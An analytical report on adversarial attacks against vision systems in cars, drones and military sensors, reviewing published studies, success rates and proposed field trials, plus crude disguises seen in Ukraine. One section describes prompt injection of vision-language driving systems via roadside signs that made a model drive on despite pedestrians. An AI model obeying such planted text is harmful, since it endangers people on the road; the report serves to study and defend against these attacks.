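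Signs are harder to hide and easier to fake when a car stores a sign after reading it once. Suppose the car has n separate moments in which it could read a sign. An attack that hides the sign with probability p at each moment has to succeed at all of them, so its overall chance is pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that fakes a sign with probability p at each moment needs to succeed only once, so its overall chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with p = 0.1 and n = 20, that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

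These figures assume that the outcome at each moment is independent of the others, but successive frames look much alike. If every moment had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the faking attack 10%. The true figures probably lie between those for independent moments and those for identical ones.

The chances of hiding or faking a sign also depend on the number of moments in which the car can store one. At 30 mph a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so 20 moments would mean it can store a sign in about a ninth of a second. Wang and colleagues think two to five moments is a realistic minimum. With five, the chance of hiding the sign rises to 59% and the chance of faking one falls to 41%.

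The success rate also varies with distance. The stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, tested on the detector used to design them, hid a stop sign in almost every frame from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames from between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 57%. But a car that remembers the signs it has detected would usually have read the sign at close range, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the stickers would hide the sign from such a car only 6.6% of the time. For the attacks by Zhao and others, on detectors not used to design them, they estimate that hiding a stop sign would work 12% of the time and faking one 64%.

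But memory can't be the whole reason the attacks failed on the cars. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car that missed stop signs did store them. Much of the result is probably because the attacks transferred poorly to the manufacturers' secret models. The low speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is. At 5 mph a car has six times as long to read a sign as at 30 mph, which gives a hiding attack many more chances to fail.

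### Fake signs

The only attacks Wang and colleagues tested on the cars were ones that hide signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that fake signs, using posters that look like adverts or graffiti to people but like road signs to a detector.

To make a fake sign, Ma and colleagues start with a program that generates pictures from a written description. They repeatedly adjust its inputs to raise a detector's score for the chosen sign. They also use a separate model, which compares pictures with text, to steer the result away from looking like the real sign. This takes 27 minutes on one graphics card. In simulated scenes, their fake stop signs fooled eight detectors an average of 82.7% of the time, although they had used only one of the eight to design them. The fakes by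 Zhao and others succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector they were designed for, but no more than about 20% of the time on any of the other seven. Ma and colleagues say they don't know why their pictures work so well on detectors they weren't designed for.

They then tested 60-centimetre posters on production cars from two leading brands, driving past ten times in each arrangement and clearing the car's memory between runs. The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, in the tests of one car, a sign warning of children crossing. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of the runs. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about the cars' memory, since a single misreading is enough to make a car display the sign. The result is much stronger evidence than the rooftop test that an attacker can fool a production car without knowing its software, though it covers only two cars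 and two kinds of sign.

An attacker could also put up an ordinary fake sign, so the computed version is useful only if people don't recognise it as a stop sign. The team tested this with 121 volunteers. About 21% thought the fakes showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for real ones. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might notice something strange by the road even if they didn't know what it was for.

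Filters didn't stop the attack. One reduced its success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With another, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but 83% of the fakes got through.

Both teams measured what appeared on a screen inside the car. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision if the car braked by itself. If the car only displayed the limit, most drivers would ignore it. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older attacks never made it stop, apparently because the detector registered their fakes too late for the car to react.

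### Driving systems that can read

Some developers are building driving systems on vision-language models, which take in pictures and respond in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the appeal of such systems, which can explain their decisions and may handle unexpected situations that older software cannot. But because they can also read, an attacker can use a roadside placard for prompt injection, in the same way as putting instructions in a web page.

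In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that signs can change the decisions of DriveLM, a research driving system, running on GPT-4o. When pedestrians were crossing the road and someone held up a sign reading "Proceed", the system correctly decided to stop, but it decided to drive on when the same word was shown in different colours. The researchers' program searches for the wording, colours, font, size and position that work across many pictures of a scene. A person would see the resulting signs but would not obey them. The signs changed DriveLM's decisions in 81.8% of cases, and their best success rate on a real robotic vehicle was at least 87%.

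The attacker in that study can't see the model's internals but knows its general instructions and can practise attacks on it beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker with neither advantage and still reports more than 80% success against a ground robot with a camera, at different distances, in different light and with motion blur.

Other 2026 attacks use computed patterns against the whole driving system instead of its sign reader. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim and shows a series of patches that gradually steer it to a place the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes. In *Off the Rails* (2026), researchers used recorded drives to test a patch against systems that plan a route directly from sensor data. The share of cases in which one system came dangerously close to a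 collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, though in a detailed test on one drive the patch never sent any system off the road or into the wrong lane. For *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers wrapped a 1:18 model car in computed camouflage, which succeeded against detectors 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector.

None of these studies used a production car, and an attack that does well in such tests may not work on one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could leave the complete driving system unaffected. Tracking software may fill the gap when a detector misses an object in some frames, and the car may have time to react once the detector finds it. But the paper also describes patterns on the road surface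 that made automated steering take the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

### What would settle the question

Investigators have traced no publicly known crash to a computed pattern, though crashes with no attacker are well documented. The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, especially as the basic method has been public since 2017. It is weaker evidence that they don't work. Investigators could easily mistake the stickers for graffiti, and Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker who uses a screen can delete the message afterwards. Most cars that read signs also still have a driver who can ignore the dashboard.

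A decisive test would use production cars from several makers on a closed track, at normal speeds, by day and at night, with automated driving switched on. One team would prepare the patterns without access to the software, but with a rented car of each model to practise on. The testers would record whether the car brakes, steers or fails to stop, rather than what its screen shows. They would also need far more than three runs, because a pattern that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, with 95% confidence. Thirty failures out of thirty would bring that limit below 10%.

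The testers should also try the same cars with covered signs, plain fakes and random stickers. If cardboard over a stop sign fools the cars as often as a computed pattern does, the pattern's main advantage to an attacker is that people are less likely to notice it.

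## Whether computed patterns hide targets from military sensors

A reconnaissance drone usually films a vehicle from much farther away than a car's camera films a road sign, so a pattern on the vehicle covers fewer pixels. An army can also search with radar, which doesn't register paint. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how well such differences protect military systems from being fooled.

In RAND's scenario, an army searches for an important enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and equipment that intercepts messages. Its analysts can look at only a small part of the data, so software examines all of it and people check what the software flags. Decoys could swamp the analysts with false alarms, but RAND left them out because of limited time and money and its sponsor's preference.

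### What the attacker needs to know

The first experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. The team attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much information the attacker had.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
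| Only the training pictures | 16% |
| Only the design | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

In one experiment, an attacker with no inside information made the classifier wrong more than four times out of five (random guessing would be right 10% of the time). This result gives little support to "high knowledge requirements", which RAND lists among its main reasons for thinking attacks impractical.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so alike that the attacker's stand-in model learned nearly the same things as the target. They blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, but accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. A secret collection of military images would probably differ from an enemy's by more than a blur, and the experiment can't show how much that larger difference would help the defender.

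The team also tried two defences. The first split the training pictures among three models and kept two in reserve, in case an enemy stole the one in use. Each model then had fewer pictures to learn from, and was only 10% to 12% accurate when the attacker had no inside knowledge of it. The second defence shuffled each picture's pixels in a secret order. This made attacks much less effective but also cut accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

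### A Jeep seen from a drone

For the physical test, the team fixed printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route through a remote site with dense foliage and open desert. A photographer filmed the drive from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team had computed the patches with full knowledge of three detectors, two trained on overhead images of built-up areas and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert.

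When the team digitally pasted the patches into images from the detectors' training datasets, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches were much less effective. From a height of 100 feet, they could make a detector identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The comparison slightly overstates how much effectiveness the patches lose when printed, because the scenery also changed. One detector often misidentified the Jeep as a building even without a patch, an ordinary error caused by distribution shift.

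Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy would need a patch at least the size of a football field to fool aerial surveillance from a realistic distance, such as 250 kilometres. A patch that large could hide only something that rarely moves.

Whether a patch works depends on how many pixels it covers, which depends on the lens as well as the distance. If a detector needs 40 pixels along a vehicle's length to recognise it, a patch a third as long as the vehicle is about 13 pixels long at the limit of detection, whether the camera is 50 metres away or 50 kilometres. Distance therefore protects the searcher only if the detector can still recognise the vehicle after the pattern has blurred, as happened with the Jeep. RAND recommends detectors that can recognise very small targets, or several detectors working at different scales, because a pattern that fools software at one scale is unlikely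 to fool it at all of them.

RAND's team also found that they couldn't reproduce some published attacks at all, and suspected that researchers had reported only their best examples.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND argues that even a nearly perfect patch wouldn't hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, software that misses the vehicle in 99% of frames still detects it every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues think a clever program could track the vehicle from these detections.

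The average is correct, but the gaps between detections may be much longer than it suggests, because successive frames are not independent. The same is true when a car's camera films a road sign. RAND's calculation assumes that each frame has an independent 1% chance of detecting the vehicle, which would make the chance of it going unseen for a whole minute (1,800 frames) 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 70 million.

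If detection instead succeeds or fails in all 30 frames of each second together, the software still detects the vehicle in 1% of frames, but in one-second bursts about 100 seconds apart. The chance that the vehicle goes undetected for a full minute rises to 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 1.4 kilometres in those 100 seconds, compared with 46 metres in the 3.3 seconds between detections when frames are independent.

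If detections in each frame are independent, tracking is difficult for a different reason. Detectors raise false alarms, so a cautious tracking program may wait for two detections in a row before reporting anything. If each frame has a 1% chance of a detection, that takes about five and a half minutes on average. A program that accepts single detections would be faster, but it would have to work out which ones were real. RAND's figure therefore shows that a target with a good patch can still be detected occasionally, but not that software could track it.

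### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through vegetation and snow. Metal objects with right angles usually look bright. To fool the radar, an attacker has to change the echoes. One way is to use a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided metal shape that sends the pulses straight back. A reflector one foot wide can look as large on radar as a 500-square-metre object.

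Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar pictures. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0% to 100% for both finding vehicles and naming them correctly. The score fell from 57% to 32% when the team added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After retraining on pictures with reflectors, the detector scored 56% on vehicles with a reflector at the centre.

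This is good evidence that developers can quickly repair the damage from a familiar trick. It is weaker evidence about computed attacks on radar, because a reflector is an ordinary object and the team computed only its position, in a side experiment on a few pictures. The team also expects that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely, though the bright spot might prompt the searcher to send a camera. RAND concludes that target-recognition software adds no practical weakness that the radar didn't already have, since false radar signals can deceive analysts too.

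The experiments with speech are harder to interpret. A program that identified speakers from Mandarin recordings was right 82% of the time. The team compared a computed attack, which adds noise that people can't hear, with three crude changes.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
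| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% did a lot of damage, and people couldn't hear the difference. RAND takes this as evidence that simple methods beat computed ones. But the computed attack was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, and the team tested it on programs that identify speakers. In its intended use, it could make a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", and it succeeded every time the attacker could feed the recording straight into the program.

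The computed change didn't survive being played aloud and sent by radio. When the team broadcast recordings with a small transmitter, static kept the program from transcribing even the unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a newer method, FAKEBOB, needs only the target system's responses to queries and worked 70% to 100% of the time over the air, although such tests usually put the loudspeaker beside the microphone in a quiet room. They also found the crude changes easy to spot in a statistical analysis of the recordings, while the computed one was much harder to distinguish. They think speech is the one area where AI could add a new risk.

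### Combining the sensors

RAND recommends combining the sensors' results, which engineers call sensor fusion. The simplest way is a majority vote. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from the camera software 90% of the time, radar misses it 20% of the time, and radio interception misses it 50% of the time. If the three fail independently, at least two detect the vehicle only 45% of the time. Treating any single detection as an alarm raises the detection rate to 91% but also produces more false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, the single-detection rule raises one in 14% of them, compared with less than 1% for the majority vote.

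RAND prefers a third method because of the Uber crash in Arizona, where two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a vote would have failed too. In this method, the software keeps a running list of objects and matches each new detection to an object already on the list, even if the sensors disagree about what it is, so evidence builds up over time. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and investigators reported that the updated version would have avoided the collision.

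RAND did not build or test such a system for finding military targets. The system's benefit would depend on how often its sensors fail together. For example, a launcher parked in a tunnel with its radio off is hidden from all three sensors without any computed pattern.

### Patches that worked from 40 metres

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had better results with printed patches than RAND did. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Both cameras were above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. They put a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet of printed paper on the roofs of a grey, a white and a blue car. They were trying to fool YOLOv3, a 2018 detector they had trained on overhead pictures of cars.

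YOLOv3 gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1, and users commonly discard detections that score below 0.5. On the side street, the roof patches cut the cars' average scores to between 20% and 34% of normal. A car that normally scored 0.9 would score about 0.3 or lower and disappear from the results.

The drone test was less convincing. With a patch, the blue car kept 21% of its usual score, the grey car 51% and the white car 75%. A white car that normally scored 0.9 would still score 0.67, so the detector would usually find it. The blue car was in shade and had scored lower than the others even without a patch. These differences suggest that a patch's failures cluster by car and lighting, and RAND's 3.3-second average is misleading when failures cluster.

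The attackers also had unusual advantages. They knew everything about the detector, and they computed each patch from hundreds of pictures of the place where they would use it. An army hiding a vehicle would rarely have pictures taken by the enemy's own drone.

In digital tests by Du and colleagues, a roof patch of random colours lowered the scores by 29% on the side street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for computed patches. They didn't print a random patch, so it's unclear how much of the effect on the real cars came from covering the roof.

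*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), from Incheon National University, includes a table of physical results, but it repeats figures credited to Du and colleagues, so it isn't a second field test. The paper's digital tests are new. A computed roof patch lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision from 56% to 6%, while a random one lowered it to 20%, almost three quarters as large a drop. Computing the pattern appears to matter more for the detector's scores, which the computed patch cut by 73% and the random one by 29%.

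In both papers, the pattern that did best in digital tests did not do best in physical ones. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than a roof patch in the digital tests but worse on the real side street, where they left the grey car with 43% of its usual score and the white car with 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips matter more outdoors, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

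### Decals that a printer can make

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, accounted for the limits of printing and distance while computing the pattern. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than specified. They then restricted the program to colours the printer could produce and removed detail that a camera couldn't resolve. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, so about seven of its 256 columns merge into each pixel.

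The team tested the decals in a simulated city from heights of 19 to 63 metres. The decals had almost no effect against four detectors. The computed decals hid 3% to 7% of the vehicles, while an ordinary, uncomputed decal of the same size hid 1% to 5%. Computing the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. This strongly supports always testing an uncomputed pattern alongside the computed one.

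The decals did better against segmentation software, which assigns a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Even there, success against one program seen from nearly overhead fell quickly with height:

| Simulated height | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69.1% |
| 30–40 metres | 18.2% |
| 40–50 metres | 6.7% |
| 50–63 metres | 3.6% |

How well the decals worked also depended on viewing angle. Across all heights, they hid 29% of vehicles seen from within 10 degrees of directly overhead and none seen from more than 60 degrees from overhead.

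Shrestha and colleagues also found a reason why attacks that work well on a single picture may be weak in practice. When they computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. But an attacker in the field has to use one decal designed for every vehicle and every position, and that kind succeeded on only 42% of the same pictures.

The team stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. They scaled the distances so that the miniatures looked as large as real vehicles would from the air. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never hid the vehicle, which puts the true success rate below 13.3% with 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is also below that limit, so the test couldn't show whether real decals do worse than simulated ones. The team warns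 against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Woo and Lee are cited as independent evidence that adversarial patches weaken in the physical world, but those physical results come from Du and colleagues, who considered the threat realistic.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues measured how far the scores fell, whereas Shrestha and colleagues counted vehicles that the software no longer detected at all. Shrestha's decals had to resemble a chosen design, which left the program only 1,386 values to adjust. Shrestha and colleagues also tested their pattern on a box truck and two pickups that they hadn't used to compute it, while Du and colleagues prepared each patch for one particular place. The decals are closer to something an army could mass-produce, while Du's patches are closer to something it could make for a single site it knew well.

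### Drones that follow a person

Distance gives a drone much less protection against computed patterns when it flies close to its target. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a chosen person, usually from less than 20 metres away. Police forces use such drones, and criminals could use them to stalk people or carry explosives.

The drone's software draws a box around the person it is following and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern that makes the software draw the box too small. The drone then moves closer, as if the person had walked away. If the box shrinks to a fraction k of its proper size, the drone has to move to k times its original distance to restore it. With k at 0.4, a drone that started 15 metres away would stop at 6 metres. The pattern is designed to keep working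 as the drone approaches, so that it can draw the drone within reach of a net gun or into a crash.

The umbrella succeeded every time against a drone that the team had built and whose tracking software they knew fully. It also worked on three commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. This is the best evidence so far that people without access to a commercial drone's internals can defeat it with a computed pattern.

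However, the umbrella is weak evidence that a pattern can hide a vehicle. It doesn't make anyone invisible, and it covers a much larger part of its target than a roof patch does at 60 metres. Drawing a drone closer might help someone capture it if it is a surveillance drone, but would be disastrous if it is meant to explode on reaching its target.

### Training a detector to ignore patches

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried to make aerial detectors harder to fool when only a few hundred labelled pictures of a site are available. Adversarial training was unstable with so few pictures, so they made two simple changes to the pictures instead. They blacked out everything except the cars, to stop the detector relying on the background, and pasted randomly coloured patches onto the cars so that the detector would learn to ignore the patches. A detector trained only on the altered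 pictures began to report cars in empty background, so they mixed the original pictures back in for the last stage of training.

On Du and colleagues' side-street pictures, a YOLOv3 detector trained this way gave unaltered cars an average score of 0.92. A new patch computed specifically to fool it lowered the average to 0.62, while similar attacks lowered the averages of detectors with other defences to between 0.14 and 0.30. But the strongest of several further attacks reduced ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the usual threshold.

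With a printed patch on a real car, the average was 0.75 for ARMOR, 0.38 for a detector trained only on ordinary pictures of the street and 0.01 for one trained without pictures of the street. Wang and colleagues computed the patch for the last detector, so the test doesn't show how ARMOR would do against a printed patch designed to beat it. ARMOR also does worse on moving cameras. In pictures with motion blur but no patch, it scored 0.65 and the detector trained on ordinary street pictures scored 0.95.

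The same team measured how well a YOLOv3 patch transferred to YOLOv11n, a much smaller and newer detector. The patch only lowered the score of a version trained on the street from 0.66 to 0.55, which still counts as a detection. This result supports RAND's view that not knowing the enemy's software is a real handicap better than RAND's own experiment with CIFAR-10 does.

### How the tests compare

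| Physical test | Height or distance | What the attacker knew | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 120 m | The detectors | Three Faster R-CNN detectors | No effect above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | The detector and the site | YOLOv3 | Average scores fell by 25–80% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21–49 m | The detector | RetinaNet | Two model vehicles, hidden in 0 of 21 photographs |
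| Xie and colleagues | Within 20 m | First everything, then no internals | Their own drone and three commercial ones | Drew all four types closer |
| Wang and colleagues | 40 m | The undefended detector | YOLOv3 with ARMOR | Average score stayed at 0.75 |

The printed patch in the ARMOR tests hid a full-size car from a detector it was not designed to fool, but that detector was a retrained copy of the intended target. No other attacker hid a full-size vehicle from unfamiliar software, and no patch worked from above 60 metres. RAND's conclusion therefore still holds for high-flying aircraft, mainly because nobody has published a field test that contradicts it. Du and colleagues' patches had a large effect at 131 feet with a different camera and detector, so RAND's figure of 100 feet is not a general limit. The risk is greater for small drones that fly low, especially if they run software that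 an enemy can freely download and study.

Attackers are also getting better at fooling unfamiliar detectors. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four detectors to compute camouflage for a whole vehicle, choosing detectors that responded to different features. But their simulated camera stayed within 40 metres of the vehicle, and the camouflage worked less well from the side.

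The evidence has other gaps. YOLOv3 was eight years old in 2026. Both Woo and Lee and the ARMOR team relied on Du and colleagues' material. The newer studies all used ordinary colour images, but armies also use thermal cameras, which record heat and might not show a printed pattern.

### Designing a field trial

A decisive trial would use full-size vehicles in several kinds of terrain, and the cameras, radar and detection software that an army flies. As in the test proposed for cars, the team preparing the patterns wouldn't see the software but could practise on drones it had bought or captured. Each vehicle would make the same runs four times: bare, under an ordinary camouflage net, with a random pattern, and with a computed pattern of the same size. The order would vary so that changes in the light didn't favour any one condition.

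The testers should report how many pixels each vehicle covered and the drone's height, so that others can apply the results to a different lens. They should also keep every frame and publish the longest gaps between detections, which would replace RAND's 3.3-second estimate with a measurement. The most important result for the searcher is whether an analyst received an alert in time to act, first from the camera alone and then from all the sensors together.

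The testers would need many separate runs, because thousands of frames of one parked truck are not independent tests. If the computed pattern hid vehicles much more often than the net and the random pattern did, RAND would be wrong about that kind of drone. If the random pattern worked as well as the computed one, the enemy would have no reason to compute a pattern.

The trial should also include buses and farm vehicles carrying patterns computed to make them look like military targets. None of these studies tested this from the air.

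## Disguises and decoys that need no computation

RAND found that cheap methods often fool software as effectively as computed ones. US Marines showed how crude such a method can be in a test described by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's agency for experimental technology, was developing software for its Squad X programme to warn soldiers when people approached. For six days, Marines walked around in front of a robot so that its software could learn what people look like. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot undetected, as Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts.

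Business Insider reports that eight Marines took part in a test of a robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and that its software detected none of them. Two somersaulted towards the robot for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches stripped from a fir tree.

Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the trial to Scharre, said that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. The software had learned only about walking. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) quotes a passage in which Root adds that a human "would have easily seen through" the tricks.

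This was a distribution shift that the Marines caused deliberately. Suppose that 99% of the people who approach a sensor walk upright and 1% move in some odd way, and that the software detects 99% of the walkers but only 10% of the others. In a test on ordinary passers-by, it detects 98% of people. If an opponent who knows about the gap moves in the odd way every time, detection falls to 10% without any change to the software. The opponent needs no weights, gradients or stand-in model to do this.

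The Marines had supplied the training data themselves, so they knew what it lacked. An enemy would have to guess, but could easily guess that the data probably included people walking. Accounts of the trial give no detection rate for Marines who simply walked up, so the software may have been poor at detecting people even without disguises. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. A newer detector, trained on far more varied pictures, would probably recognise a somersaulting man. The cardboard box may be harder, because a picture of it mostly shows a box. A human observer would become suspicious because boxes don't normally move across roads.

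### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage at the Engels-2 air base, some 300 miles from Ukraine. Later pictures showed other aircraft covered in tyres. CNN reporters Cotovio and Mezzofiore could not verify the reason in *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*. Experts suggested that the tyres might add protection against drones or make the aircraft harder to see. According to Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones*, a NATO official thought the tyres were a defence against drones but did not know whether they would have any effect.

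In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI. She said that once tyres are on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as official confirmation of its own theory, but that theory concerns image-matching missile seekers, which are a different technology from the computer vision models Moore described.

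The theory was about missile seekers that match images. Such a seeker compares what its camera sees with a library of target pictures loaded before launch. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared cameras to find their targets at the end of their flight. If tyres spoil the match, planners can in principle load a new picture that includes them. A learned detector has no such library, and correcting it usually takes many newly labelled pictures and another round of training. Moore evidently meant learned detectors, since she talked about labelling and retraining.

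Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some of these detectors, but not that they ever made a Ukrainian weapon miss, and she gave no figures. Earlier that year, her colleague Michael Foster had described the tyres' purpose more cautiously in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, saying the Russians were "presumably" trying to defeat whatever was targeting the bombers.

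The best chance to find out whether tyres can disguise aircraft from targeting software came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into the country. Footage showed tyres on the wings of some aircraft, according to Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025). Officials in Kyiv said the raid had destroyed or damaged more than 40 bombers and a radar plane. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) describes 117 remote-controlled drones with operators miles away, who would have recognised a bomber under tyres. However, Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the drones used AI trained on old Russian planes in museums to hit weak spots. If software did the aiming,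 the tyres failed to save at least some of the aircraft, but if people did, the raid didn't test the tyres as a disguise. Nobody has published a comparison of losses among aircraft with and without them.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks painted in black and white, some with zebra stripes and others with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered even the wheels. The stripes are supposed to stop software from recognising a truck. Ukraine had been attacking Russian supply routes with Hornet drones, which use AI to help find targets, and an open-source group had located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. The Royal Navy painted ships in similar patterns in the First World War to make their speed and course harder to judge.

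Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the classifier's training pictures. As with the Marines, this requires no computation. The digital tests of roof patches give the idea some support, because patches of random colours also lowered detectors' scores, though by less than computed patches did.

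Stripes don't help a truck once a drone has locked on to it. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described machine vision in these drones as memorising a picture of a target and locking on to it, which means the drone memorises any stripes along with the truck. Stripes could help earlier, while the software is searching the road for objects to show the operator. A Hornet's operator can reportedly pick an object that the AI has flagged and leave the drone to attack it, which would allow one person to supervise several drones. If the AI doesn't flag a striped truck, the operator may never look at it.

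Anyone who looks will notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) points out that the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck themselves, even through a camera. He adds that Ukraine could train drones to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The researcher Branka Marijan notes in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that paint also does little against a thermal camera.

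Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said on 3 June that his men would burn the trucks whatever their colour (United24 Media, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026). He would have had good reason to say so even if the paint worked. A count of striped and plain trucks hit on the same roads would be much better evidence, but neither army has released one.

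### Decoys fool people too

A decoy is meant to cause a false positive, unlike tyres and stripes, which are meant to cause false negatives. In November 2026, pictures appeared of pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says the decoys are probably meant to fool Hornet-2 drones, which Russian bloggers say can find targets on their own, but that there are no reliable data on whether the decoys work. Much of the story rests on Telegram channels and a twelve-second video, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*.

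There is more evidence about decoys that fool people. Ukrainian units protect their Patriot air-defence systems with copies made of painted wood, metal and broken equipment. A crew stays nearby to move the parts so the site looks inhabited. In Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, two US Army officers supporting Ukraine note that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. The officers credit the decoys, but some of the Russian claims may be propaganda, so they don't measure how many copies Russian analysts mistook for real systems.

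The decoys don't have to be very good copies. Jamming and air defences have pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, and in a blurred picture taken from high up, a wooden launcher looks much like a real one. Software that gets the same picture has no more detail to work with. A decoy that also deceives a careful analyst is therefore weak evidence that the software is brittle, though the zebra stripes, if they work, are better evidence.

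Cheap drones make expensive decoys harder to justify. A Russian Iskander missile costs up to $4 million and the decoy it destroys up to $25,000, according to Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*. A missile near the top of that price range costs Russia many times what the decoy costs Ukraine. But a Hornet drone reportedly costs $6,000, so a $25,000 decoy costs more than the drone that destroys it and loses money unless it saves something valuable. That may be why Russia is using mannequins and old pickups. Some inflatable aircraft from China cost only a few hundred dollars, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*.

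### Repainting against retraining

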